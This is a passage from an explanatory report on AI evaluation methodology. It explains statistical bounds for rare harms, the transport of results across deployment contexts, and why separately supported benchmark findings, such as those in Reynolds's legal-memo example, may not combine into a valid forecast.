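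Each of these lines is based on only ten scenarios, so the slopes are uncertain. The lines also compare scenarios within a model, and three models are too few to show whether people get better results from models with higher scores. The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users.

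A team can include people in an invariance test by running trials with them, but this costs much more than running a benchmark. The results may also become outdated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, since a different model version or more experienced users could change the result.

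### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a team examines 100,000 conversations and finds no instance of a serious harm. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of conversations. The largest rate that the data do not rule out at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the team sees no cases in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3 per 100,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could have about 300 such harms daily at that rate. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million conversations without a case.

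The bound is looser if the grader is imperfect or the conversations are not independent. If the grader misses half of all cases, the bound doubles to 6 per 100,000. If the conversations come from 5,000 people and the harm affects the same people repeatedly, the team has only 5,000 independent observations, and the harm could affect as many as 60 per 100,000 people.

Comparing contexts is harder still. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 per 100,000 conversations in one context and 2 per 100,000 in another. With 100,000 conversations from each, there is a 12% chance of finding no cases in either, even though the second rate is 20 times as high. A team could not show that the ratio of the rates was within any useful margin.

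Concentrating tests on risky conversations can help. Suppose a harm can occur only in a type of conversation that makes up one in 1,000 of the total, and the team finds no cases in 100,000 conversations of that type. The upper limit on the harm's rate across all conversations is then about 3 per 100 million. This is another use of weighting, and it requires the team to know how common the risky conversations are and to be right that the harm cannot occur elsewhere. For deliberate attacks, it is difficult to know how common those conversations are without data on real attackers.

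### Harms and changes with no outcome data

Some outcomes lack data only because nobody has counted them. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. With better records, an invariance test could include them.

Other outcomes have not happened yet. A team cannot fit a line for a tool nobody has built or a kind of harm nobody has recognised. Deployment can also change the conditions that produced the data. People who have received good answers for months may stop checking them, and records from the first weeks will contain only their earlier, more careful behaviour. A team can add the later months as a new environment, but only after the failures have happened.

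Pearl and Bareinboim give a medical example of such feedback. Once a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies start selling products that lower cholesterol, which changes how cholesterol relates to treatment. They derive a new transport formula for this case, assuming that a drug still has the same effect on disease at each level of cholesterol. This assumption is plausible if cholesterol helps cause the disease. The equivalent assumption about a benchmark score is much less plausible once developers train for the benchmark.

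In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) address cases where no transport formula exists or there are no data from the new population. Their method assumes that the mechanisms change by no more than a stated amount, and it gives a range for the answer instead of a single value. Take the context where half of use is agentic, and suppose experts are confident that a planned tool will leave the chat rate unchanged and keep the agentic rate between its current 200 and 600 per 100,000. The overall rate must then lie between 105 and 305 per 100,000. This range helps a company plan, but it depends on the experts' limit, which data from the existing tools cannot test.

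### Why separately tested steps may not form a chain

Most real deployments combine several shifts. The table shows what an invariance test needs for each.

| What changes | Can the test include it? | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of uses, with the same failure rate in each | Yes | A failure rate for every use and its share in the new context |
| A use nobody sampled, or the failure rate within a use | Only with new data | Outcomes from that use |
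| The model's training or instructions | Only with new data | Outcomes from the adapted model |
| The people who use the answers | Only with new data | Trials with such people |
| The rate of a very rare harm | Only with very large samples | About three million conversations without a case to show a rate below one in a million |
| Future tools, feedback or unrecognised harms | No | An assumed limit on the change, until outcomes exist |

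A hospital might try to cover several rows by combining published studies. One study relates benchmark scores to errors in a model's drafts, and another measures how many errors doctors catch. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two such findings can each be well supported and still not justify a conclusion drawn from combining them.

The studies may leave part of the application untested. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. If the application fails to find a controlling case in 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both findings are true, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only for invented citations.

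Something similar has happened with real legal-research tools. Companies advertised them as free of hallucinations because they searched a trusted database, but Reynolds cites a study that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to two companies' tools.

An analyst who joins two studies has to check that they concern the same system, cases, operating conditions, outcome and period, or supply evidence that bridges any difference. The shifts in the table create such differences. For example, a new mix of uses changes the cases, and later training changes the system.

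The combined forecast can be wrong even when all five match. Let B be a benchmark score, D the defects in a draft, and Z the defects that remain after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible values of D. A study of review usually estimates P(Z | D), which is a safe substitute for P(Z | D, B) only if the score says nothing more about the final result once the draft's defects are known. This has the same form as Prentice's fourth condition for surrogate endpoints.

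Suppose a high-scoring system has 10 defects per 100 drafts and a low-scoring one has 30. Reviewers catch 36 of the 40, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts 1 remaining defect for the high scorer and 3 for the low scorer. But reviewers may catch all 30 of the low scorer's defects because they are obvious, and only 6 of the high scorer's 10 because most of those are omissions. The high scorer would then have 4 remaining defects and the low scorer none, which reverses the predicted order.

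One could object that "defect" was too broad a category. Reynolds agrees that counting omissions separately would reveal the problem, but an analyst can't do that from a published average unless the original study also kept the detail.

A company can avoid the chain by measuring the final outcome in its own setting. This can justify using a particular system, but it does not validate the benchmark, because one system has only one score and cannot show how outcomes vary with scores. Reynolds illustrates this with invented results for a law firm that tolerates defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. For questions about termination clauses, 1 of 200 memos had a defect, and the upper 95% bound was 2.35%, within the firm's limit. For questions about notice periods, 18 of 200 had defects, and even the lower 95% bound, 5.90%, exceeded the limit. The firm could approve the first use and reject the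 second without knowing the model's benchmark score, but it would have no estimate for the next version until it tested that version.
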